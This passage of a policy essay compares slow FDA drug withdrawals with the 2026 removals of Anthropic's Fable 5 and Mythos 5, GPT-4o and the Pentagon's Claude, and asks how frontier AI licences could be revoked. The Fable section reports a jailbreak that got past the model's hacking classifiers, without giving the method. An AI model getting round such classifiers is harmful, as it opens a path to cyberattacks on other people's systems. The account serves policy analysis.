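After the evidence arrives, FDA staff have to prepare a case for withdrawal. Even after an advisory committee had voted, this took about five months for Avastin and eleven for Makena.

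For *Pharmaceutical Drugs of Uncertain Value*, Herder (2019) interviewed 23 current and former FDA leaders about the agency's trouble enforcing follow-up studies. Herder attributes this trouble to too few resources, poor coordination inside FDA, weak legal powers, and opposition from companies and patients when the agency tries to withdraw an approved use. Herder found that officials were fully aware of these problems but seemed resigned to them. Officials have an obvious interest in blaming failures on small budgets and weak laws, so their accounts can't show how much each problem mattered. Their accounts of opposition are more persuasive, since they would know whether the prospect of a fight deters them.

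There is some evidence that weak legal powers were not the main problem. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no overall change in the time to a drug's first safety action after Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007, although some actions came earlier. The new powers may have helped while something else, such as having more drugs to monitor, slowed the agency. A first safety action is also usually a warning, so the finding is only weak evidence about removal.

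Milder measures can delay removal, because a regulator that has added a warning to the label has a reason to wait and see whether it works. Graham testified that the 2002 Vioxx label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. FDA nevertheless treated the matter as largely settled until the APPROVe results two years later.

### An agency judging its own approval

Graham's explanation for the delay over Vioxx was that the division that approves a drug comes to regard it "as its own child".

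Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who commented on the Avastin hearing, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA's power depends heavily on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, politicians and patients. Companies comply with its demands, and doctors trust the drugs it approves, because they believe it is competent and protects the public. Officials therefore pay close attention to how a decision will look to each of these groups.

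FDA officials risk little embarrassment when they refuse a drug, because the patients it would have helped mostly never find out. Withdrawing a drug can look like an admission that FDA was wrong to approve it, and the patients who lose it know what they have lost. On this view, officials can be slow to withdraw drugs without being lazy or corrupt.

But concern for reputation can also favour withdrawal. The FDA looks bad if it leaves a dangerous drug on sale, as it found after Vioxx. Gyawali and colleagues argue that failing to act after a negative trial damages public confidence far more than withdrawing the drug does. Because the theory can predict either delay or speed, it is easy to fit to a case once the outcome is known. To predict the outcome, it needs some way to tell which audience will matter more in that case.

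The table gives mixed support to the simple version of Graham's explanation. It fits Vioxx and, by his account, Rezulin and Lotronex. It does not fit Avastin, Makena or Tavneos, which CDER approved and then itself proposed to withdraw. European regulators also reviewed their own approval of Tavneos and revoked it within about six months. An accelerated approval may be easier to reverse because everyone knew it was provisional, so reversing it is less of an admission of error. Tavneos had an ordinary approval, but CDER could say that the company had misled it.

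One remedy would be to let someone other than the approving agency decide, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (2023) finds a precedent in FDA's history. To apply the 1962 effectiveness requirement to thousands of older drugs, FDA asked for help from the National Academy of Sciences, which assembled 180 specialists in 30 panels. The programme assessed more than 3,400 drugs and lasted until the early 1980s. The enormous volume of work makes this a poor test of outside judges, but bringing them in didn't make the process fast.

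### Rezulin and the value of delay

Rezulin (troglitazone), a diabetes drug, could cause acute liver failure, which Graham said was usually fatal without a transplant. It left the British market in December 1997 and the American market in March 2000. In between, CDER relied on risk-management measures that Graham called "utterly ineffective". He believed the continued sales had probably killed or severely injured thousands of Americans, but gave the senators no calculation for that figure.

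Graham said he understood that the manufacturer was making about $2 million a day from Rezulin. If sales held steady, the 27 months between the two withdrawals were worth about $1.6 billion, far more than any legal bill. A company making that much has a financial reason to pay for almost any study, meeting or label change that delays removal by a few weeks, even if it expects to lose in the end.

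Graham's research had helped to end Rezulin's sales, so he was hardly neutral. He said many safer diabetes drugs were available throughout. That is true of diabetes drugs in general, but the two closest substitutes, Avandia and Actos, reached the American market only in 1999. FDA asked for Rezulin's removal after comparing its effects on the liver with theirs, so a defender of the agency could say it acted once patients had an equivalent drug to switch to. The British withdrawal is also weaker evidence against FDA than it seems, because a different company sold the drug in Britain and withdrew it only months after launch, when it had few users and little revenue to lose there.

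Revenue helps explain why sponsors resist withdrawal, but it doesn't reliably predict which ones will. Vioxx earned about $7 million a day worldwide in 2003, more than three times Graham's figure for Rezulin, yet Merck withdrew it within a week of hearing about the APPROVe results. Oncopeptides fought to keep Pepaxto's approval when the drug had no American sales. Merck had defended Vioxx for four years while the evidence was ambiguous, and stopped when APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, left it with few arguments. Continuing to sell the drug would also have exposed Merck to lawsuits from every new heart attack patient. Revenue may therefore matter most while a company can still tell itself and others that the product is probably fine.

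### The right to a hearing

Hearings probably don't cause most of the delay, because withdrawal is slow even when nobody asks for one. The failed cancer uses were withdrawn a median of 1.6 years after the negative results, almost all without a contest. In the contested cases, the time from the confirmatory results to the final decision was about 2.0 years for Avastin, 2.8 for Pepaxto and 4.1 for Makena. A formal contest thus seems to add between a few months and a few years to an already slow process.

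This comparison probably understates the effect of hearing rights, because the prospect of a long case strengthens a sponsor's bargaining position even if the sponsor never asks for a hearing. That prospect may account for some of the 1.6 years.

It may also overstate the effect, because companies are more likely to contest a withdrawal when the evidence is mixed. A case like Makena's, with one positive trial and one negative, would take a while under any procedure that let both sides present their arguments.

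### Users with nothing else to take

Patients rarely organise to keep a drug when another one does the same job. Makena and Elevidys had no close substitute, and both had energetic defenders. The National Consumers League helped to run a patient advocacy alliance that defended Makena. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the alliance met the White House Domestic Policy Council as part of its campaign. The league's director, Sally Greenberg, said its many donors included the drug's two successive makers, but that they had no role in the advocacy. She said their support had begun before FDA tried to withdraw Makena.

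When a company funds such groups, it is harder for FDA to tell how many patients object and how strongly. The funding doesn't show that the patients were wrong, because a group can be sincere and still help the company that funds it.

Doctors and insurers can also keep a product in use. Gyawali and colleagues checked the leading American cancer guidelines for 14 of the failed uses and found that eight still had one of the two highest levels of recommendation. Since Medicare relies on these guidelines, it may have to keep paying even after a withdrawal. Pink Sheet suggested that private insurers may have continued to cover Makena because there was no other treatment.

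Even so, organised users don't always slow the procedure. Women pleaded for Avastin at its hearing, but FDA finished the case in 11 months. Organised users had more influence over Elevidys, where officials could reverse a decision overnight without explaining why. The Avastin hearing may have made it harder to lobby FDA in private, though easier to do so in public.

### Why a regulator might be right to go slowly

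So far, delay has looked like a fault. But removing a good drug also hurts people, and the bowel drug Lotronex shows how.

Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, could cause severe constipation and ischaemic colitis, an injury to the bowel from poor blood flow. Its maker withdrew it in November 2000, less than a year after approval. Many patients with severe symptoms had found nothing else that worked, and they campaigned to get it back. FDA let it return in June 2002 for women with severe cases, with restrictions on prescribing. Those women had gone a year and a half without a treatment that FDA now considered worth its risks.

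Graham described the same events as a scandal. He said the trials before approval had already shown strong evidence of colitis, and that CDER's safety reviewers were told to help bring the drug back. He also said that a director from the office that had approved Lotronex removed material from a safety reviewer's talk the day before an advisory committee met to consider the drug's return. If so, the committee did not see all the options, which makes its support less reassuring. But the women who wanted the drug may still have been right. The final outcome suggests that a restricted approval in 2000 would have been better than either the original broad approval or the complete removal.

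In two of the failed cancer uses, a negative average result had hidden the fact that the drug helped some patients. Iressa, a lung cancer drug, failed to show a benefit in its confirmatory trials, and FDA restricted access to it within six months. FDA later approved it again for patients whose tumours had a particular mutation. Gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, returned to the market at a lower dose and for a different group of patients.

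The trade-off can be written down roughly. Suppose there is a probability p that a drug does more harm than good, that it causes a net harm H each month if so, and that it gives a net benefit B each month if not. Keeping it on sale for a month while the evidence comes in has an expected cost of p × H. Taking it off sale for that month costs (1 − p) × B. Removal is the better interim choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

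Most phenformin users would lose little without the drug, because they could take insulin or change their diet, so even a moderate suspicion of harm justified suspending it. A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy might lose a lot if his treatment stopped, since lost muscle does not come back, so stopping it would require stronger evidence of harm.

The same formula applies to a drug that FDA has not yet approved. Patients lose B when the agency refuses a good drug, just as they do when it removes one, so this loss alone cannot justify an easier standard for staying on the market than for entering it. The case for slower removal has to depend on something that changes at approval. A drug that has passed FDA's review is more likely to be good than an average applicant, which lowers p. Some patients are also already stable on it, and switching can harm them even if the alternative is equally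 good on average.

These reasons justify care, and a wind-down when patients need time to switch, but they don't justify most of the delays in the table. FDA spent much of the Makena case settling disputes about documents and waiting for rulings, neither of which produced evidence about whether the drug worked. The difficulty of switching also can't justify letting new patients start a doubtful drug during the dispute, as Britain recognised when it barred new patients from Tavneos before revoking the authorisation.

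### Which causes the cases can separate

Comparing all ten cases at once is not very informative, because they differ in too many ways. Pairs of similar cases are more useful.

Avastin's case was much shorter than Makena's under almost the same procedure, although Avastin's sponsor had more revenue at stake and its users were at least as visible. Hearing rights, revenue and organised patients therefore can't easily explain the difference in length. Makena had no approved alternative, which may have made officials more cautious, but how FDA ran the case probably mattered too.

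Tavneos comes closest to a controlled comparison, because American and European regulators had both approved it and their scientists came to oppose it at about the same time. Late evidence and reluctance to admit a mistake therefore explain little of what happened afterwards. The remaining explanations are the procedure and the company's resistance, which are hard to separate because the procedure encouraged the company to resist.

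Comparing Elevidys with Ixchiq gives a cruder test. FDA reversed course only on Elevidys. Its users were better organised, but the evidence against giving it to boys who could walk was also weak, so either fact could explain the reversal.

Drugs with more users almost always have more revenue and a sponsor with more to spend on lawyers, so nobody can tell from these cases how much each factor slows removal. The lack of an alternative is even harder to interpret, because it gives patients a reason to lobby and the regulator a legitimate reason to wait, and both lead to the same delay.

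The theory that agencies protect their own approvals has the same problem. Before FDA proposes a withdrawal, an official who can't face admitting a mistake and an official who finds the evidence unclear will both ask for another study. To tell them apart, we would need to know when FDA's staff first thought the drug should be withdrawn, and what they and the company then said to each other. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that such private communications may have affected the decisions they studied, and argue that FDA and the manufacturers should publish the key information. For Vioxx, some of this information became public only because Graham testified.

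## AI models already taken out of use

The United States had no statute in 2026 under which a regulator licensed frontier AI models, so no regulator had revoked such a licence. But people have lost AI models they were using, and these cases help show which causes of delay in drug withdrawals might recur. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and the controls lasted 18 days. The models were only three days old, so few people depended on them. Users depended far more on GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, and on Claude when the Defense Department began to phase it out in 2026.

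### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking.

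Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of these safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening and the next morning.

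Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. This was a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which made the removal faster than any of the emergency drug suspensions.

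### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign person could have access to the models. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the rule also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, with criminal penalties for violations, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The company disabled both models for all customers, although the letter had not ordered it to switch them off. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's notice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

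Americans thus lost access as a side effect of the deadline. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to verify some American customers and keep serving them.

The order also differed from a suspended drug approval because Anthropic had no licence to suspend. It had not needed one until the letter arrived. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

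Lawyers doubted that the law authorized an order this broad. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreign nationals of every country.

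Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal basis at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers. Users never see a model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work), so it is hard to say that Anthropic releases the technology to them.

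Anthropic complied and negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left Legion little to win.

### What the government and Anthropic said

The day after the order, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and had issued the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. In July, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks.

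Anthropic objected to the evidence that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that companies could hardly release new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to remove a model.

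Anthropic also objected to the process. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios quoted a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

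Anthropic's own later tests supported its position on the jailbreak. Several less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June that Fable had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

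The government's better argument concerned jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable might be about as dangerous as the model without them. Anthropic had conceded that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. The discovery of a flaw within three days is evidence that people could find worse ones, though weak evidence after so much testing.

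The order also covered Mythos 5, seemingly because officials were worried about who was using it. Fable's jailbreak doesn't explain its inclusion, since Mythos 5's users already had most of the abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

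The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military contracts, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Critics could therefore suspect a grudge, and because the letter stated no evidence, officials had little to rebut them with. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, said in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the controls, argued that every AI model will have flaws that need patching, and that patching them is ordinary software engineering.

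The harm-benefit test for suspending a drug also applies to AI models. Most people lost little when Fable went offline, because they could use Opus 4.8 or another company's model and had managed without Fable the week before. Even a modest chance of a serious attack could therefore justify a short suspension. The case for suspending Mythos 5 was weaker, because the trusted organisations were using it to protect their systems. CEPA, a policy institute, complained that the order had hurt cyber defenders. The government could have suspended both models without withholding its evidence from the company that had to fix the problem.

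### The return of the two models

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June but resumed. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department, calling the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

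So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model, since the government could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. Califano had made a similar exception for a few phenformin users.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with those it found, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

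By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and measured that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. During the talks, officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they settled for much less. Anthropic wrote that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the centre did find the old safeguards that strong, the technical case for removing Fable looks weak.

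It isn't clear why the government lifted the restrictions. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Next Web noted that several outlets credited industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but that officials had not said so. It was also unclear why FDA reversed its decision on Elevidys.

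In June, the time pressure was on Anthropic. Unlike a sponsor in an ordinary drug withdrawal, it lost its best product on the first day, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It therefore had a strong reason to accept conditions rather than spend months in court testing a doubtful legal theory. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the government lacked both a standard process for evaluating such risks and milder remedies for the risks it found.

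### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT. These included GPT-4o, which was about a year old and had been the default for most users. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations continued with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explains that OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing among confusingly named models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

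*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users complained at once and some cancelled their subscriptions. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying users. All of them had access by 12 August, and Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o again.

Much of the protest used the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main reasons for it. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and were less productive without it. Others had become attached to it as a companion and felt grief and betrayal when it disappeared. The study also found that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a campaign about fairness. A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted posts from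 the movement by theme, and its figures imply about 57,400 classifiable posts. Some concerned the notice period, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacements were ready. These studies explain the protesters' reasons but can't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o also made it harder to judge whether removing it was good for them. Days before the removal, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, said that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for advice about their lives, but that suddenly taking away that support could hurt them. A regulator that found a model harmful to dependent users would face the same problem, and might need to withdraw the model gradually to protect them.

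On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed (OpenAI (2026)). If the user base was close to the 700 million weekly users of the previous August, 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Fifteen days was not obviously "plenty of notice", but users had already had six months since the first removal to try the alternatives.

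OpenAI kept the model available for those six months because of the protest. Its use fell steadily while OpenAI improved the replacements, and this made the final removal easier, though some of the drop may have come from GPT-5 being the default.

### Claude at the Defense Department

In a dispute over contract terms, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing uses, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Hegseth announced the same day that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. The department later limited the ban on contractors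 to their work on defence contracts.

A memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders and contractors 180 days to phase out Anthropic's products. It affected systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies could grant exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists".

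The deadline then moved from 27 August to 2 September and later to 29 September, 214 days after Hegseth's announcement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Claude is hard to remove partly because contractors may not know which applications use it. Software companies often build on each other's products. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use by 1 August and remove Claude by 1 September. Paperwork also caused some of the delay. The last extension came from a second memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days, and the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own one-page order. The technical work therefore needed less than the full seven months.

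On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department's mistake had been to be "solely reliant on one model". The work on Maven, a widely used system for analysing intelligence, had moved months earlier, and its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Michael had an interest in calling the transition a success, but the early move suggests that even an important system can change models fairly quickly if suitable ones exist. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. By early October the department had stopped using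 Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

### What the courts did about the phase-out

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In late March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government-wide ban. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and sped up the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude, but Anthropic remained shut out of defence contracts.

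On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, and noted that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the order still left the military free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

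Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

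The long litigation worked against Anthropic because the department kept removing Claude while the case continued. The department had almost finished by the time of the Washington decision, 210 days after Hegseth's announcement. A victory for Anthropic might have made future contracts possible again, but it would have come too late to prevent the disruption.

### Comparing the three removals

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude at the Defense Department |
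|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Secretary | OpenAI | President and Defense Secretary |
| Stated reason | Risk of misuse for hacking | Simpler choice of models | Limits on military use |
| Earlier use | Three days | About a year | Built into many military systems |
| Notice | Hours | None in 2025, 15 days in 2026 | Six months, later extended to seven |
| Substitutes | Older Claude models, rival models | GPT-5 and its successors | ChatGPT, Grok |
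| Protest | Security experts, lawmakers, industry | Users, some of whom cancelled | Anthropic's lawsuits |
| Reversal | Controls lifted after 18 days | Restored within days, retired six months later | None at the department, but Lin blocked the wider ban |

Substitutes existed in all three cases but did not prevent protest. OpenAI considered GPT-5 a better model, but people who valued GPT-4o's style did not accept it as a replacement. Whether a substitute is good enough therefore depends partly on what people used the old model for, and a regulator relying on test scores could easily misjudge this.

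Decision-makers seem to have based the length of notice more on how an abrupt removal would affect them than on what users needed. The Defense Department gave itself six months because an abrupt removal would have hurt it. OpenAI and Lutnick gave other people no notice, and both had to back down. This pattern rests on only three cases, and Lutnick could reply that a security threat leaves no time for notice.

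The military case also suggests that an entrenched model can be removed. Claude was deeply embedded, and the department still removed it within about seven months. But the department wanted Claude gone, could order its staff and contractors to comply, and had the money to buy alternatives. A hospital or small business that lost a model against its will would have none of these advantages.

None of these cases involved a model that was both considered dangerous and heavily relied on. Fable was the only one removed because of a claimed danger to the public, and it had barely come into use. People relied much more on GPT-4o and on the military's Claude, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to simplify its product, and the Defense Department stopped using Claude because of a dispute over terms. The drug cases suggest that removal is hardest when a regulator wants to withdraw a product because of its risks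 and its users badly want to keep it, and AI has not yet had a clear example of this.

Nobody revoked a licence granted under a statute in any of the three cases. Lutnick imposed a new licence requirement, OpenAI discontinued its own product, and the Defense Department stopped being a customer and tried to make others stop too. No regulator had reviewed evidence, approved a model for sale and then had to decide whether new evidence justified withdrawing that approval. The cases therefore can't show who would bear the burden of proof in such a dispute, how long a hearing would take, or whether officials would hesitate to admit that they had been wrong to approve a model.

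## What the drug record implies for frontier AI licences

Several writers have proposed licensing frontier AI models roughly as the FDA approves drugs. They explain in detail how a model would earn a licence but say much less about how it would lose one. The drug cases suggest that rules for revoking a licence would be harder to design than rules for granting one, and that a regulator that removes products slowly should be more cautious about licensing them.

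### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the United States should have an agency that licenses the most capable AI systems and "can take that license away". The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes this testimony alongside similar proposals.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full scheme adapted from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start a very large training run. The developer and the regulator would then agree on safety requirements and on experiments to test each one. A model that passed would get a deployment card stating how the developer could offer it, and possibly how to shut it down in an emergency. After release, the regulator would repeat capability tests, collect incident reports and inspect the developer. If an inspection went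 badly, the regulator could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The scheme includes little detail on how revocation would work. *Certified Safe* rates 13 challenges, from fraudulent test results to a shortage of staff, but not the difficulty of removing a model that people rely on. It also argues that certificates need not be renewed regularly because frontier AI advances so quickly. The regulator would then have to notice a problem and act on it, as the FDA does with an ordinary drug approval.

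For monitoring after release, *Certified Safe* draws on *Safe Before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They point out that FDA reviews data on approved drugs every six to twelve months and makes companies report incidents to a central registry. Such reviews help a regulator notice harm sooner, but Makena and Tavneos stayed on sale long after FDA's staff had concluded that they should be withdrawn.

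Daniel Carpenter, whose account of the FDA stresses its reputation, has also written about the idea with Ezell in *An FDA for AI*. *Certified Safe* cites them for the view that whether a given obstacle would defeat such a scheme "is an empirical question". The drug record supplies some of the evidence about removal.

AI Now is more doubtful about what a regulator can do after release. It sees a "significant drop" in FDA's ability to act, and in its record of acting successfully, once a product is on sale. It expects AI to be harder to regulate at that stage than drugs, because companies build AI products from many suppliers' components and it is difficult to tell which component caused a harm. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug, and insurers can stop paying for it, without waiting for FDA. Use of Avastin for breast cancer had fallen by 63% before FDA withdrew that approval. Few people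 are in a similar position to limit the use of an AI product.

AI Now also notes that FDA can threaten to refuse a company's future products. This threat could be stronger in AI, because a developer that releases a new model every few months would soon need the regulator's approval again. The developer might agree to withdraw a model voluntarily more readily than a drug company would withdraw a drug. But officials could also use the threat to make demands unrelated to safety.

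### Powers over released models in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but the European Commission can act against the model afterwards. *Article 93* of the Act allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

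The article uses the word "request", but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes it as a power to require these steps. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) came into force. It includes an emergency power to keep a model off the market before the Commission has opened a case that could end in a fine. To use this power, the Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage and make a prima facie (first-look) finding that the developer has broken the AI Act. Before any fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary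 findings and can see the documents they mention.

The Commission can therefore stop access first and hear the full argument later, which FDA usually can't do. But the emergency power requires an apparent breach, so it may not cover a model that proves dangerous even though its developer followed every rule. This gap is probably small, because the Act puts extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and a serious danger would often be a sign that the developer had neglected those duties.

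A staff shortage could matter more than any gap in the law. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and says few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The FDA needed months to prepare its cases against Avastin and Makena even after its advisers had voted, and a small office dealing with several developers at once could easily take longer.

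The United States has no comparable statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework and said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because developers now know what may happen if they refuse. The think tank is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

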